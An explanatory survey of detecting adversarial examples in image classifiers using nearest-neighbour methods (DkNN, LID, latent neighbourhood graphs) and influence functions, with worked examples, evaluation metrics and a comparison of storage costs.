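# Detecting adversarial examples with nearest neighbours and influence functions, and the cost of doing so on large datasets

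## What is an adversarial example, and why compare it with the training data?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a machine learning model gives a wrong answer. The usual target is an image classifier, a program that names what a picture shows. For example, a classifier may label a photograph of a panda correctly, but give a different label after an attacker changes the pixel values by amounts too small to see. Some defences try to detect such inputs instead of making the classifier immune to them, and some of these detectors compare each new input with the classifier's training data. They look for the training examples nearest to the input in the network's internal representation, those that most influenced the prediction, or both. These detectors need access to the training data, so their memory and computation requirements grow with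 the dataset.

### How a small change flips the answer

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a network return a wrong label of their choosing, and they found a hard-to-see change for every network and image they tried. In one set of photographs, the network AlexNet labelled every altered picture an ostrich.

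Whether a change to an image causes an error depends much more on the direction of the change than on its size. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues added random noise so heavy that a person could hardly read the digits, and the model still classified about half of them correctly. Targeted changes roughly a sixteenth as strong reduced accuracy to zero.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains why small changes to each pixel can add up to a large change in a model's output. Suppose a model multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results. An attacker who may change each value by at most ε can increase the total most by raising every value with a positive weight and lowering every value with a negative one. With n values and weights of average size m, the total moves by εmn, so the effect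 grows with n even though the limit on each value stays the same. For a colour image with 150,000 values, an ε of 0.007 and an average weight size of 0.01, the total moves by about 10.5. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move it by about 0.03.

Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough to linear to be vulnerable to small changes, because designers favour components that are easy to train. An ε of 0.007 was enough to change the answer of GoogLeNet, a large image network of the time. *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2018) adds that each stage of the network magnifies the disturbance from the stage before. Work on the explanation continues, for example in the theory paper *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), whose title states its result.

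Two further findings show why defence is difficult. An attacker may not need access to the network under attack, because adversarial examples often fool other networks too. In the digit experiments of Szegedy and colleagues, images made to fool one classifier caused error rates from 2% to 87% in another, depending on the pair. A defender also can't rely on low confidence to reveal an attack. One of the digit classifiers that Goodfellow and colleagues attacked misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

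### What the standard attacks limit

An attack has to keep its changes small, and Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, set out three common ways to measure their size. The L0 distance counts how many pixels differ. The L2 distance is the straight-line distance between the two images, which can stay low when many pixels change a little. The L∞ distance is the largest change to any single pixel value. A fourth measure, L1, adds up the sizes of all the changes.

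In *Detecting Adversarial Samples Using Influence Functions and Nearest Neighbors*, Cohen, Sapiro and Giryes (2019) tested their detector, NNIF, against the first six attacks below.

- FGSM, the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues, limits the largest change to any pixel value and makes that change in a single step.
- PGD, projected gradient descent, has the same limit but searches within it over many steps. The standard version comes from *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017).
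- JSMA limits the number of pixels it touches. It comes from *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015).
- DeepFool looks for the smallest change, usually in L2 distance, that alters the label at all. *DeepFool* (2015) shows it finding smaller changes than FGSM does.
- The Carlini-Wagner attack, or CW, exists in L0, L2 and L∞ versions. Cohen and colleagues used the L2 one.
- EAD keeps the sum of all changes small, and *EAD* (2017) treats the L2 attack as a special case.
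- AutoAttack runs four attacks under one chosen limit, with no settings to tune, and counts the defence as beaten on an image if any of the four succeeds. It comes from *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020).

### Detecting an attack instead of resisting it

One response to adversarial examples is to make the classifier itself harder to fool. The main method is adversarial training, in which developers attack the network while they train it and teach it the right answers to the attacked images. Goodfellow and colleagues used it to cut a digit classifier's error rate on FGSM images from 89.4% to 17.9%. But adversarial training takes a lot of computation and can lower accuracy on clean images (Yun, Masukawa and colleagues, 2025, *A Few Large Shifts*).

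A detector is a separate test that accepts or flags each input and leaves the classifier unchanged. If the classifier labels a picture of a panda "school bus", the detector only has to find that something is wrong with that label, not identify the panda. Developers can add a detector to a network they have already trained and adjust how strict it is by moving a threshold.

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that detecting adversarial examples is closer in difficulty to classifying them correctly than most researchers had assumed. Suppose a classifier with a detector is robust up to distance ε: it accepts the clean image and labels it correctly, and it either correctly labels or flags any input within ε of that image. We can use it to classify an attacked image at most ε/2 from the clean one. If the detector accepts the attacked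 image, we keep its label. Otherwise, we search within ε/2 of the attacked image for an input that the detector accepts, and use that input's label. Such an input always exists, because the clean image is within that distance. Any input we find is at most ε from the clean image, so its label must be correct. The result is a classifier that resists attacks up to ε/2 without flagging anything.

Nobody can run that search on a deep network in reasonable time, so the proof does not provide a better classifier. Tramèr instead uses it to check whether a detector's claimed results are plausible. The construction needs no extra training data, and the evidence so far suggests that a lack of data limits robust classifiers more than a lack of computation does. Surprisingly strong results for a detector therefore deserve as much doubt as surprisingly strong results for a classifier. Tramèr checked 14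 published detectors, and the results reported for 12 of them implied a classifier far more robust than any known.

### Layers, embeddings and neighbours

A deep network computes its answer in stages called layers. Each layer turns the list of numbers from earlier layers into a new list, in which each number is the output of one small unit called a neuron. In an image network, the early layers tend to detect shapes and colours, later ones tend to detect parts of objects, and the last one gives a score for each class. An embedding is the list of numbers that one of these layers, usually the one just before the class scores, produces for an input.

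Two inputs are close in embedding space when their lists are similar. The usual measure is again straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between the two lists. The k nearest neighbours (k-NN) of an input are the k stored examples whose embeddings are closest to its own. The stored examples form the reference set, which is often the whole training set. A k-NN classifier takes a vote among the neighbours' labels. Cohen and colleagues cite several studies in which that vote largely agreed with the network's output, which is some reason to treat the neighbours as a guide to what the network's answer is based on.

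All the detectors in this family assume that a sound prediction should be supported by training examples that the network processes much as it processes the input. Papernot and McDaniel make this a rule for any credible classification. A clean image of a panda should have other pandas as its neighbours at every layer. If an attack makes the network classify the image as "school bus", the pixels have barely changed, so its neighbours should still be pandas at first but must change at some later layer. DkNN, Papernot and McDaniel's method, checks the neighbours' labels at every layer for this change, while NNIF tests whether the training examples that most influenced the prediction are also near neighbours of the input.

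This is a hypothesis about how attacks behave, and no theorem guarantees it. At the last layers, a successful attack may well have many neighbours that are all school buses, so counting their labels there would reveal nothing odd. Goodfellow and colleagues also noted that adversarial examples refute the assumption that closeness in embedding space is the same as looking alike, since two images that no person can tell apart end up far enough apart in the network to get different labels. Another problem is that the embedding comes from the same network that the attacker is manipulating.

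### Two kinds of attacker

How much that problem matters depends on what the attacker knows, but researchers use different terms for this, so the same attack can be "white-box" in one paper and "black-box" in another. Carlini and Wagner use "white-box" for an attacker with complete access to the network. Cohen and colleagues reserve it for an attacker who also knows the detection method, and use "black-box" for one who has all the network's parameters but does not know that a detector is in place. Elsewhere, "black-box" often means that the attacker cannot see the weights and can only send in inputs and look at the outputs. Yun and colleagues call their two main settings "Limited Knowledge" and "Perfect Knowledge" instead.

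We should distinguish what an attacker knows about the classifier from what they know about the detector. From here on, a white-box attacker is one who knows the classifier's weights. A detector-unaware attack uses those weights but does not account for any detector. A detector-aware attack, also called adaptive, is designed to fool both the classifier and the detector. By these definitions, the tests that Cohen and colleagues call "black-box" are white-box and detector-unaware. Detector-aware attackers also differ in how much they know. The one in the NNIF paper knows the method and the training data, but not the detector's fitted parameters.

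A detector's good result against one kind of attacker is weak evidence that it will work against the other. *Learning to Verify* (2026) warns that a detector can look effective against fixed attacks and then fail once the attacker minimises the detector's score as part of the attack.

### Measuring a detector

Most detectors compute a score for each input and flag the input if its score exceeds a threshold. The false positive rate is the share of clean inputs flagged, and the true positive rate is the share of adversarial inputs flagged. Lowering the threshold raises both rates.

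AUC (area under the curve) summarises a detector's performance across all thresholds in one number. It is the chance that a randomly chosen adversarial input scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 50% is no better than guessing and 100% is perfect separation.

System robust accuracy is the share of attacked inputs that a classifier and detector together either classify correctly or flag. Yun and colleagues measured it on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. Under a detector-unaware Carlini-Wagner attack, their classifier alone got 47.17% of the images right. They added a detector that looks for inconsistencies between the network's layers, set to a 5% false positive rate. It flagged 90.46% of the attacked images, and the classifier got some of the unflagged ones right, which brought system robust accuracy to 96.14%. On clean images, the classifier alone was right 92.49%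 of the time. With the detector added, the system classified correctly and let through 88.63% of them.

When attacks are rare, a detector with a 5% false positive rate can raise mostly false alarms. If one input in 1,000 is an attack, then 100,000 inputs contain 100 attacks and 99,900 clean inputs. Even if the detector catches every attack, it also flags 4,995 clean inputs, so about 98% of its alarms are false. Yet its AUC is at least 95%, since every attack scores higher than 95% of the clean inputs. For even half of the alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.1%.

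Security researchers call this the base-rate fallacy. In *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, Erbacher (2022) traces the warning to Stefan Axelsson's 2000 paper on intrusion detection and finds that most machine learning systems in that field still raise false alarms on the order of one time in a hundred.

AUC is not enough to tell whether a detector works at such low rates. A detector that scores 99% of attacks above every clean input and the remaining 1% below all of them has an AUC of 99%, and it can catch 99% of attacks with no false alarms. A detector that scores every attack just below the top 1% of clean inputs has the same AUC, but it catches nothing at any false positive rate under 1%. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) therefore recommends computing AUC only over false positive rates that a user would accept. It also recommends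 reporting precision, the share of alarms that are real, which is about 2% in the example above.

The rarity of attacks also affects where to set the threshold, and whether to use the detector at all. Yun and colleagues calculated overall accuracy on clean and attacked inputs combined, with FGSM attacks on one input in 1,000. It was 91.75% at a 1% false positive rate and 88.53% at 5%. By the same calculation, their classifier would score about 92.4% without a detector, slightly better than either. But overall accuracy counts a wrongly flagged clean input the same as a successful attack, so an operator who fears attacks far more than false alarms may still want the detector running.

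## How do an input's nearest training neighbours give an attack away?

A detector can use an input's nearest neighbours in several ways. DkNN checks whether their labels match the model's answer. Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), an older measure that researchers first used to detect adversarial examples in 2018, ignores the labels and measures how quickly distance grows from one neighbour to the next. The Latent Neighborhood Graph (2021) gives a second neural network the neighbours' embeddings and a graph of which neighbours lie close to one another. Each method caught many attacks that weren't designed to evade it in its authors' own tests, but DkNN and LID often did much worse when other researchers changed the attack or the set-up.

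### Counting labels with DkNN

DkNN keeps the trained network but changes how the answer is computed. Papernot and McDaniel first run the training set through the network and store every layer's output for each image, along with its label. A new input then goes through four steps.

1. Run the input through the network and keep the output of each layer.
2. At each layer, find the k training images whose stored outputs are most similar to the input's. Papernot and McDaniel set k to 75. They compared the angle between the two lists of numbers instead of the straight-line distance, and used locality-sensitive hashing to speed up the search.
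3. For each possible label, count the neighbours, over all layers, that have a different label. This count is the label's nonconformity.
4. Convert each count into an empirical p-value by comparing it with the counts for a calibration set.

The calibration set consists of labelled images not used in training, with 750 for each of two digit datasets and 850 for a dataset of traffic signs. For each of these images, DkNN computes the nonconformity of the true label. The p-value of a candidate label is the share of calibration images whose nonconformity is at least as high as that label's. DkNN predicts the label with the highest p-value, and that p-value is the prediction's credibility.

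Here is a small example with invented counts. A network has three layers, k is 10, and an attacker has altered a picture of a panda so that the network labels it "school bus". The neighbours have these labels:

| Layer | Panda | School bus | Dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Total | 13 | 15 | 2 |

There are 30 neighbours, so the nonconformity is 15 for "school bus", 17 for "panda" and 28 for "dog". Suppose that, out of 100 calibration images, 4 have a nonconformity of 15 or more, 3 have 17 or more, and none reaches 28. The p-values are 4%, 3% and 0%. DkNN therefore predicts "school bus" with a credibility of 4%, which is low enough to be suspicious. A clean panda image might have 29 pandas among its 30 neighbours, and so a nonconformity of 1. If 70 of the calibration images have a nonconformity of at least 1, its credibility is 70%.

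DkNN can also correct the network's prediction on an attacked input. If the neighbours at layer 2 had included 7 pandas and 2 school buses, the nonconformity would have been 15 for "panda" and 17 for "school bus", and DkNN would have predicted "panda" even though the network still predicted "school bus".

Papernot and McDaniel define a second score, confidence, as one minus the second-highest p-value. In the example it is 97%, even though the answer is wrong. High confidence only means that the other labels fit badly, and an attacked image may fit no label well. Credibility is therefore more useful for detection.

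Credibility is a p-value, so if new clean inputs resemble the calibration images, flagging every input with a credibility below 5% will wrongly flag at most about 5% of the clean ones. But with 750 calibration images, credibility can only change in steps of 1/750, or 0.13%. If attacks are so rare that a developer needs a false positive rate well below that, they need a larger calibration set.

### How DkNN did against detector-unaware attacks

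On clean images, DkNN's accuracy was within 0.3 percentage points of the plain network's. Papernot and McDaniel then attacked the network with FGSM, the Carlini-Wagner attack, and the basic iterative method (BIM), which repeats FGSM in small steps. They used MNIST, SVHN (digits from photographs of house numbers), and GTSRB (traffic signs in 43 classes). The table gives the share of attacked images that received the right label.

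| Dataset | Attack | Plain network | DkNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | FGSM | 27.1% | 54.9% |
| MNIST | BIM | 0.7% | 16.8% |
| MNIST | Carlini-Wagner | 0.7% | 94.4% |
| SVHN | FGSM | 9.3% | 28.6% |
| SVHN | BIM | 4.7% | 17.9% |
| SVHN | Carlini-Wagner | 4.7% | 80.5% |
| GTSRB | FGSM | 12.3% | 22.3% |
| GTSRB | BIM | 6.5% | 13.6% |
| GTSRB | Carlini-Wagner | 3.0% | 74.5% |

The gap between the Carlini-Wagner attack and BIM probably comes from how far each one pushes an image. The Carlini-Wagner attack has a setting, κ, for how far the wrong class's score must be ahead. Papernot and McDaniel set it to zero, so the attack could stop once the wrong class was barely ahead. Many of the image's neighbours then still belonged to the original class, and DkNN could recover the right label. BIM took up to 100 steps. Papernot and McDaniel suggest that its images pick up real characteristics of the wrong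 class, which would also explain why these images often fool other networks.

These figures understate how well DkNN detects attacks, because a wrong answer with low credibility can still be flagged. On the traffic signs, most attacked images had a credibility below 50%, while the plain network often gave the wrong class a probability above 90% under FGSM and BIM. But clean images can have low credibility too, and on SVHN their scores were spread over the whole range. Papernot and McDaniel did not report an AUC or a detection rate, so we can't tell how many attacks a given threshold would catch.

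Cohen and colleagues later filled this gap by training a classifier to separate clean images from attacked ones using DkNN's p-values. The classifier was a logistic regression, a simple model that learns a weight for each p-value. On CIFAR-10, its AUC ranged from 85.20% against EAD to 96.88% against the Carlini-Wagner attack. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of ten, it ranged from 73.78% against PGD to 93.77% against Carlini-Wagner.

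Low credibility suggests that an input is unlike the training data, and attacks are only one cause of that. When Papernot and McDaniel gave the MNIST network pictures of letters, credibility averaged 6%, while the network's own probabilities averaged 33%. For digits rotated by 45 degrees, the averages were 9% and 31%. An operator may well want to know about such inputs, but they cause additional alarms that have nothing to do with an attacker.

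### Measuring dimension with LID

DkNN needs a label for every stored image. *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2018) uses an existing measure that needs only distances. If points are scattered evenly over a flat sheet, a circle with twice the radius contains four times as many points, or 2². If the points evenly fill a solid block, a sphere with twice the radius contains eight times as many, or 2³. The exponent is the dimension, so we can work out the dimension of the data around a point from how fast the number of neighbours grows with distance.

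Formally, let F(r) be the probability that a randomly drawn example lies within distance r of the input, and let F′(r) be its rate of change. The LID of the input is the value that r·F′(r)/F(r) approaches as r shrinks to zero. If F(r) grows in proportion to r to the power m, this value is m. Nobody knows F exactly, so Ma and colleagues estimate LID from the distances r₁ to r_k between the input and its k nearest neighbours:

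LID ≈ −1 / [ (1/k) · Σ ln(r_i / r_k) ]

With three neighbours at distances 1, 2 and 4, the logarithms are ln(1/4) = −1.39, ln(2/4) = −0.69 and ln(4/4) = 0. Their mean is −0.69, so the estimate is about 1.4. The estimate is higher when the neighbours are all about equally far away. For example, distances of 3, 3.5 and 4 give a mean of −0.14 and an estimate of about 7.1. Only the ratios between the distances matter, so distances of 2, 4 and 8 also give 1.4.

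Ma and colleagues expected attacked inputs to score high because an attack usually moves an image slightly off the surface on which natural images of its kind roughly lie. That surface has far fewer dimensions than the image has pixels, and an attacker can change every pixel. In the first example above, suppose the three neighbours lie on a straight line through the input, all on the same side of it. If we move the input 3 units at right angles to the line, the distances become 3.2, 3.6 and 5, and the estimate rises from 1.4 to 3.8. An attacked input is also likely to have neighbours from more than one class, which together span more dimensions than the images of a single class do.

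Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) can distinguish adversarial points from normal ones when other summaries of their neighbours can't. Ma and colleagues constructed an example in which a normal point and an adversarial one had the same number of neighbours within a fixed distance, the same average distance to their neighbours and the same estimated density of data around them, but LID estimates of about 1.5 and 4.4 respectively.

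### From the estimate to a detector

To build a detector, Ma and colleagues estimated LID at every layer of the network, which gave 26 numbers for each CIFAR-10 image. They then trained a logistic regression on these numbers, using clean images, attacked images, and images with random noise as large as the attacker's changes. They labelled the noisy images harmless so that the detector would learn to distinguish attacks from ordinary noise. DkNN, by contrast, can compute credibility without examples of attacks.

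Searching the whole training set at every layer would have been slow, so Ma and colleagues compared each input with a random batch of only 100 clean images. They used the 20 nearest as neighbours on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and the 30 nearest on SVHN. The estimator depends on how distances are distributed, and a random batch follows the same distribution as the full set, but the smaller sample makes the estimate noisier. They found that batches of 1,000 could improve detection further.

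Small batches also change what the method measures. A random batch of 100 CIFAR-10 images contains about ten from each class, so the 20 nearest neighbours of a clean image must include about ten from other classes. In the last layers, where the network has separated the classes, a clean image should have some very close neighbours and some distant ones, which gives a low dimension estimate. An attacked image that sits between two classes should be about equally far from all its neighbours, which gives a high estimate. The detector may be responding in large part to this difference in distances, which is a cruder signal than the dimension of the data right around the input.

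In these first tests, the LID detector's AUC against the Carlini-Wagner attack was 99.24% on MNIST, 98.94% on CIFAR-10 and 97.60% on SVHN. A detector that combined two earlier measures reached 93.77% on CIFAR-10. Those measures were the density of training data around the input and how much the network's answer varied when random parts of the network were switched off. LID did less well against a single-step attack closely related to FGSM, with an AUC of 82.38% on CIFAR-10. An LID detector trained only on that attack still reached 93.32% against Carlini-Wagner, so the two kinds of adversarial example have something in common.

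### Stronger settings of the same attacks

Two months later, *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (Lu, Chen and Yu, 2018) showed how much these results depended on the attack's settings. Ma and colleagues had set κ to zero in the Carlini-Wagner attack, as Papernot and McDaniel did. Lu and colleagues raised κ in steps and trained a new detector on the same attack at each value, which gave the defender the best possible chance. On CIFAR-10, the AUC fell from 99.05% at κ = 0 to 83.24% at κ = 20, and the share of attacks detected fell from 89% to 43%. The attacks still took no account of the detector, and only required the wrong class to win by a larger margin. Another group had already shown that such high-confidence examples could get past a LID detector.

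A detector trained on five values of κ caught only 45% of the Carlini-Wagner images at κ = 0, half as many as the detector trained on that value alone. Detection rates also varied with the kind of attack. At κ = 0, detectors trained on EAD caught 43% to 65% of its CIFAR-10 images, depending on the rule for choosing EAD's final image.

Lu and colleagues also tested images made to fool a different network. Many of these had no effect on the network under test, especially on CIFAR-10, so a low detection rate there did little harm. They were more effective on MNIST, where the network alone labelled only 1.8% of images correctly under the EAD attack at κ = 40. The detector flagged 31.3% of the attacked images, and another 0.8% were unflagged but correctly labelled, together giving the system a robust accuracy of about 32%.

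A likely reason for the drop is that a high-κ attack moves the image well into the wrong class, where its neighbours look like those of any other member of that class. This would also explain DkNN's trouble with BIM. But the explanation is incomplete, because Ma and colleagues' detector did better against a version of BIM that went further past the boundary between the classes. On CIFAR-10, its AUC was 99.78% against this version, which always took 50 steps, and 82.51% against one that stopped as soon as the label changed.

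Researchers have continued to use and modify LID. *Detecting Images Generated by Deep Diffusion Models using their Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2023) describes multiLID, a variant that keeps the logarithm for each neighbour as a separate number instead of averaging them. This preserves the difference between near and distant neighbours, and with ten neighbours and eight layers it gives the detector 80 numbers instead of 8. *Geometry-Guided Adversarial Prompt Detection via Curvature and Local Intrinsic Dimension* (2025) applies LID to prompts written to attack language models, and *Dimensionality-Aware Anomaly Detection in Learned Representations of Self-Supervised Speech Models* (2026) applies it to speech models. *GradID* (2025) measures the dimension of the network's gradients instead of its embeddings, where attacked inputs are expected to score lower than clean ones.

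### Building a graph of the neighbourhood

LID reduces a neighbourhood to one number per layer. In *Adversarial Example Detection Using Latent Neighborhood Graph*, Abusnaina, Wu and colleagues (2021) kept much more information about it. They described each neighbourhood as a graph, a set of points, called nodes, with links between some of them, and trained a neural network to recognise the neighbourhoods of attacked inputs. All the embeddings came from the classifier's last hidden layer, just before the class scores.

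The graph's nodes come from a reference set that contains both clean and attacked images. For CIFAR-10, Abusnaina and colleagues held back 5,000 images from the classifier's training, attacked each one, and put both versions into the set. For each new input, the method finds the five nearest neighbours in the reference set, then the five nearest neighbours of each of those, so the graph has at most 30 nodes besides the input. Going through neighbours of neighbours lets the method follow a curved surface of data, whereas a simple search around the input might jump across a gap to an unrelated part of the surface.

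The input has a link to every other node. For each pair of other nodes, the method uses the distance d between their embeddings to compute a score between 0 and 1, equal to 1 / (1 + exp(−t·d + θ)), and links the pair if the score passes a threshold. In effect, this links pairs closer than a certain distance. Abusnaina and colleagues trained t and θ together with the network that classifies the graph.

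That network is a graph attention network. Each of its four main layers replaces every node's list of numbers with a weighted mixture of its own list and those of the nodes it links to, with weights learned in training. Two further layers then classify the graph as coming from a clean input or an attacked one.

When the detector was tested on the same attack it had trained on, its AUC on CIFAR-10 was 99.88% for FGSM, 91.39% for PGD, 89.74% for Carlini-Wagner and 84.03% for AutoAttack. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, its AUC was 99.53% for FGSM, 98.42% for PGD and 86.05% for Carlini-Wagner. Results were mixed on attacks it had not trained on. After training only on Carlini-Wagner images, it reached 98.51% against FGSM on CIFAR-10, but only 63.14% against PGD and 58.47% against AutoAttack, which is not far above guessing.

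Abusnaina and colleagues also removed parts of the method to see what each contributed. With only clean images in the reference set, the AUC for PGD on CIFAR-10 fell from 91.39% to 85.62%, while the AUC for Carlini-Wagner barely changed. Without links between nodes, the AUC for PGD fell to 87.21%. Among the detector-unaware attacks, the links helped most against Carlini-Wagner on ImageNet, raising the AUC from 77.42% to 86.05%. In most other cases the gain was a few points or less, so most of the detector's performance seems to come from the neighbours' embeddings, with a smaller contribution from the graph structure.

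### The same detectors, very different scores

Abusnaina and colleagues compared their method with DkNN and LID, and both did far worse than in the tests by Cohen and colleagues. These are the AUCs from the two papers on CIFAR-10:

| Detector | Tested by | FGSM | PGD | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DkNN | Cohen and colleagues | 87.81% | 86.83% | 96.88% |
| DkNN | Abusnaina and colleagues | 61.50% | 51.18% | 61.46% |
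| LID | Cohen and colleagues | 98.18% | 93.24% | 97.82% |
| LID | Abusnaina and colleagues | 73.56% | 67.95% | 55.60% |

Several differences between the tests could explain this. Abusnaina and colleagues chose the smallest changes that still let an attack succeed more than half the time, and small changes are harder to detect. They used the L∞ version of the Carlini-Wagner attack, while Cohen and colleagues used the L2 version. They also used a different network. Their reference set held 5,000 clean images and their attacked copies, while Cohen and colleagues gave DkNN 49,000 training images to search.

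Neither paper isolates the cause, so we can't treat an AUC as a fixed property of a detector. The graph method's lead over DkNN and LID was found with small changes and small reference sets. Even under those conditions, LID did about as well as the graph method on ImageNet, reaching 99.26% against FGSM and 98.14% against PGD.

### What each method has to store

The methods differ in how much reference data they need, and in whether they need examples of attacks.

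| | DkNN | LID | Latent Neighborhood Graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence used | Labels of 75 neighbours per layer | Distances to 20 or 30 neighbours per layer | Embeddings of up to 30 nearby examples, and the links between them |
| Layers used | All | All | Last hidden layer |
| Reference data | Whole training set with labels, plus calibration scores | A random batch of 100 clean images | 1,000 to 40,000 clean images and an attacked copy of each |
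| Needs attacked examples for training | No | Yes | Yes |

DkNN needs the most storage, mainly because of the early layers. In Papernot and McDaniel's network for MNIST, the four layers produce 12,544, 3,200, 128 and 10 numbers per image. At four bytes per number, storing them for all 60,000 training images takes 3.8 gigabytes, about 80 times as much as the images themselves. The first layer takes up almost four fifths of that. A LID batch of 100 images from the same four layers would take about 6 megabytes. The Latent Neighborhood Graph on ImageNet uses up to 80,000 embeddings of 1,024 numbers each, which take at most 328 megabytes in total.

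The graph method was slow even with a small reference set. It took about 1.5 seconds per image on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, although the ImageNet reference set was about eight times as large. At these sizes, the method probably spent most of its time on something other than comparing the input with stored examples.

Storing a single layer saves space. Sitawarin and Wagner (2019), in *Defending Against Adversarial Examples with K-Nearest Neighbor*, used the same network design for MNIST but stored only the layer with 128 numbers, which takes about 31 megabytes. The 75 nearest neighbours vote on the label, so this is a classifier, not a detector. Fooling it took an average change of 2.11 in L2 distance, compared with 1.47 for the network without the vote, and accuracy on clean images fell by only 0.1 percentage points. But they had to use a different attack on the vote, which does not always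 find the smallest change that works, so the true gain may be smaller.

### Which layers carry the signal

Papernot and McDaniel counted the different labels among an image's 75 nearest neighbours at each layer. The count fell from the early layers to the late ones for both clean and attacked images, but attacked images had more different labels in the early layers. This suggests that the early layers help detection enough to justify storing them.

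Later evidence mostly suggests the opposite. Cohen and colleagues reported that their DkNN detector performed very poorly with all the layers, so they used only the last hidden layer. Ma and colleagues found that, on CIFAR-10, LID barely differed between attacked and clean images in the early and middle layers, and differed most clearly in the last layer. This may be because even clean images have neighbours with mixed labels in the early layers, so the extra disagreement an attack causes is hard to detect in a single image.

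Some detectors benefit from several layers if they can learn how much weight to give each one. In the tests by Cohen and colleagues, using every layer instead of only the last hidden one raised LID's AUC against FGSM on CIFAR-10 from 90.12% to 98.18%. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) compares six detectors on the network AlexNet and averages the results over 16 attacks. Five did better with the last hidden layer than with the outputs of all layers joined into one list. But a detector that scored each layer separately and learned how to weight the scores for each attack beat all these combinations.

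The choice of layer matters even more in models that process images and text together. *GeoDetect* (Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applied LID and the average distance to the ten nearest neighbours to several such models, using batches of 64 or 128 clean examples as the reference set. On a version of CLIP, which has separate networks for images and text, the average distance alone detected an attack on ImageNet pictures with an AUC of 99.65%.

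ALBEF has an additional network that combines image and text, and an attacker can target the combined representation. Against such an attack on ImageNet, the average distance to the nearest neighbours, which Hasanebrahimi and colleagues computed from the image network's output alone, had an AUC of 51.92%, about the same as guessing. LID, which also covered the combined representation, reached 78.77%. On TCL, a similar model, the average distance had an AUC of only 32.89% in a test that matched images with captions. The attacked images tended to lie closer to their clean neighbours than clean images did, so a detector that flags large distances would have flagged clean images more often than attacked ones.

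## What does an influence function say about a prediction?

Neighbour-based detectors look for training examples close to an input, but a close example may have had little effect on the prediction. An influence function estimates that effect by approximating how much the model's error on the input would change if a given training example counted slightly more in training. Statisticians developed the idea in the 1970s and 1980s to find the data points that most affected a fitted model. Koh and Liang (2017) introduced it to modern machine learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*. In deep networks, the estimates often differ from the change measured when researchers remove an example and retrain, although the two may not have to match for a detector to work.

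### Deriving the formula

A network's parameters θ are the numbers that determine its output. The loss L(z, θ) measures how badly the network does on an example z, which is an input together with its label. Training adjusts θ to minimise R(θ), the average loss over the n training examples. The parameters that minimise R(θ) are written θ̂.

The direct way to find an example's effect is to retrain without it, but for 50,000 images this would take 50,000 training runs. Koh and Liang's four-step derivation avoids retraining.

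1. Give example z a small extra weight ε, so that training now minimises R(θ) + ε·L(z, θ).
2. Use the fact that the gradient is zero at a minimum. The gradient, written ∇, lists how fast a quantity rises as each parameter increases. At the old minimum, ∇R(θ̂) = 0. If the parameters shift by Δ to reach the new minimum, then ∇R(θ̂ + Δ) + ε∇L(z, θ̂ + Δ) = 0.
3. Approximate the first term for a small shift as HΔ. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of R, which describes how the gradient changes as the parameters move. Ignoring products of the small quantities ε and Δ, we get HΔ + ε∇L(z, θ̂) = 0, so Δ = −εH⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂).
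4. Multiply this shift by the gradient of the loss on the test input, which gives the change in that loss. Dividing by ε gives the influence:

I(z, z_test) = −∇L(z_test, θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

The rightmost term, the training gradient, describes how strongly the example pulls on each parameter. The inverse Hessian converts that pull into a change in the parameters. The change is small in directions that would sharply raise the loss on the other training examples, and the same pull produces a larger change in flatter directions. The test gradient then gives the effect of that change for the input we are interested in.

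An example with negative influence is helpful, because extra weight on it would lower the loss, and one with positive influence is harmful. Removing an example is the same as setting ε to −1/n, so the predicted change in the loss is −I/n.

The loss on an input depends on its label. A detector has no access to the true label, so it has to use the one the network predicted. Helpful examples are then those that support the prediction, whether or not it is correct.

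### A small example

Suppose the training data are the numbers 0, 2 and 4, and the model has one parameter, θ, which is its guess for every number. The loss on a number z is ½(θ − z)², so training sets θ to the mean, 2. The gradient for each example is θ − z and the Hessian is 1. For a test point of 5, the gradient is 2 − 5 = −3 and the loss is 4.5.

| Training example | Gradient | Influence | Predicted change in loss if removed | True change |
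|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | +6 | −2 | −2.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | −2 | −6 | +2 | +3.5 |

The 4 is helpful because it pulls the mean towards 5, and the 0 is harmful because it pulls the mean away. The estimates rank the examples correctly, but the sizes of their effects are wrong. Without the 4, the mean is 1 and the loss is ½ × 4² = 8, a rise of 3.5 instead of the predicted 2.

This gap has two causes. First, the formula predicts that θ will fall by 2/3, but it actually falls by 1. The formula uses the curvature of the full training loss, and a third of that curvature comes from the example we are removing. Removing it leaves less curvature, so θ moves further. *Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) corrects for this by dividing the estimated shift by 1 − h, where h is the example's share of the curvature. Here that gives (2/3) / (1 − 1/3) = 1, and the predicted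 rise in test loss becomes 3. Second, the test loss curves upwards as θ moves away from 5, but the formula approximates it with a straight line, which accounts for the remaining 0.5.

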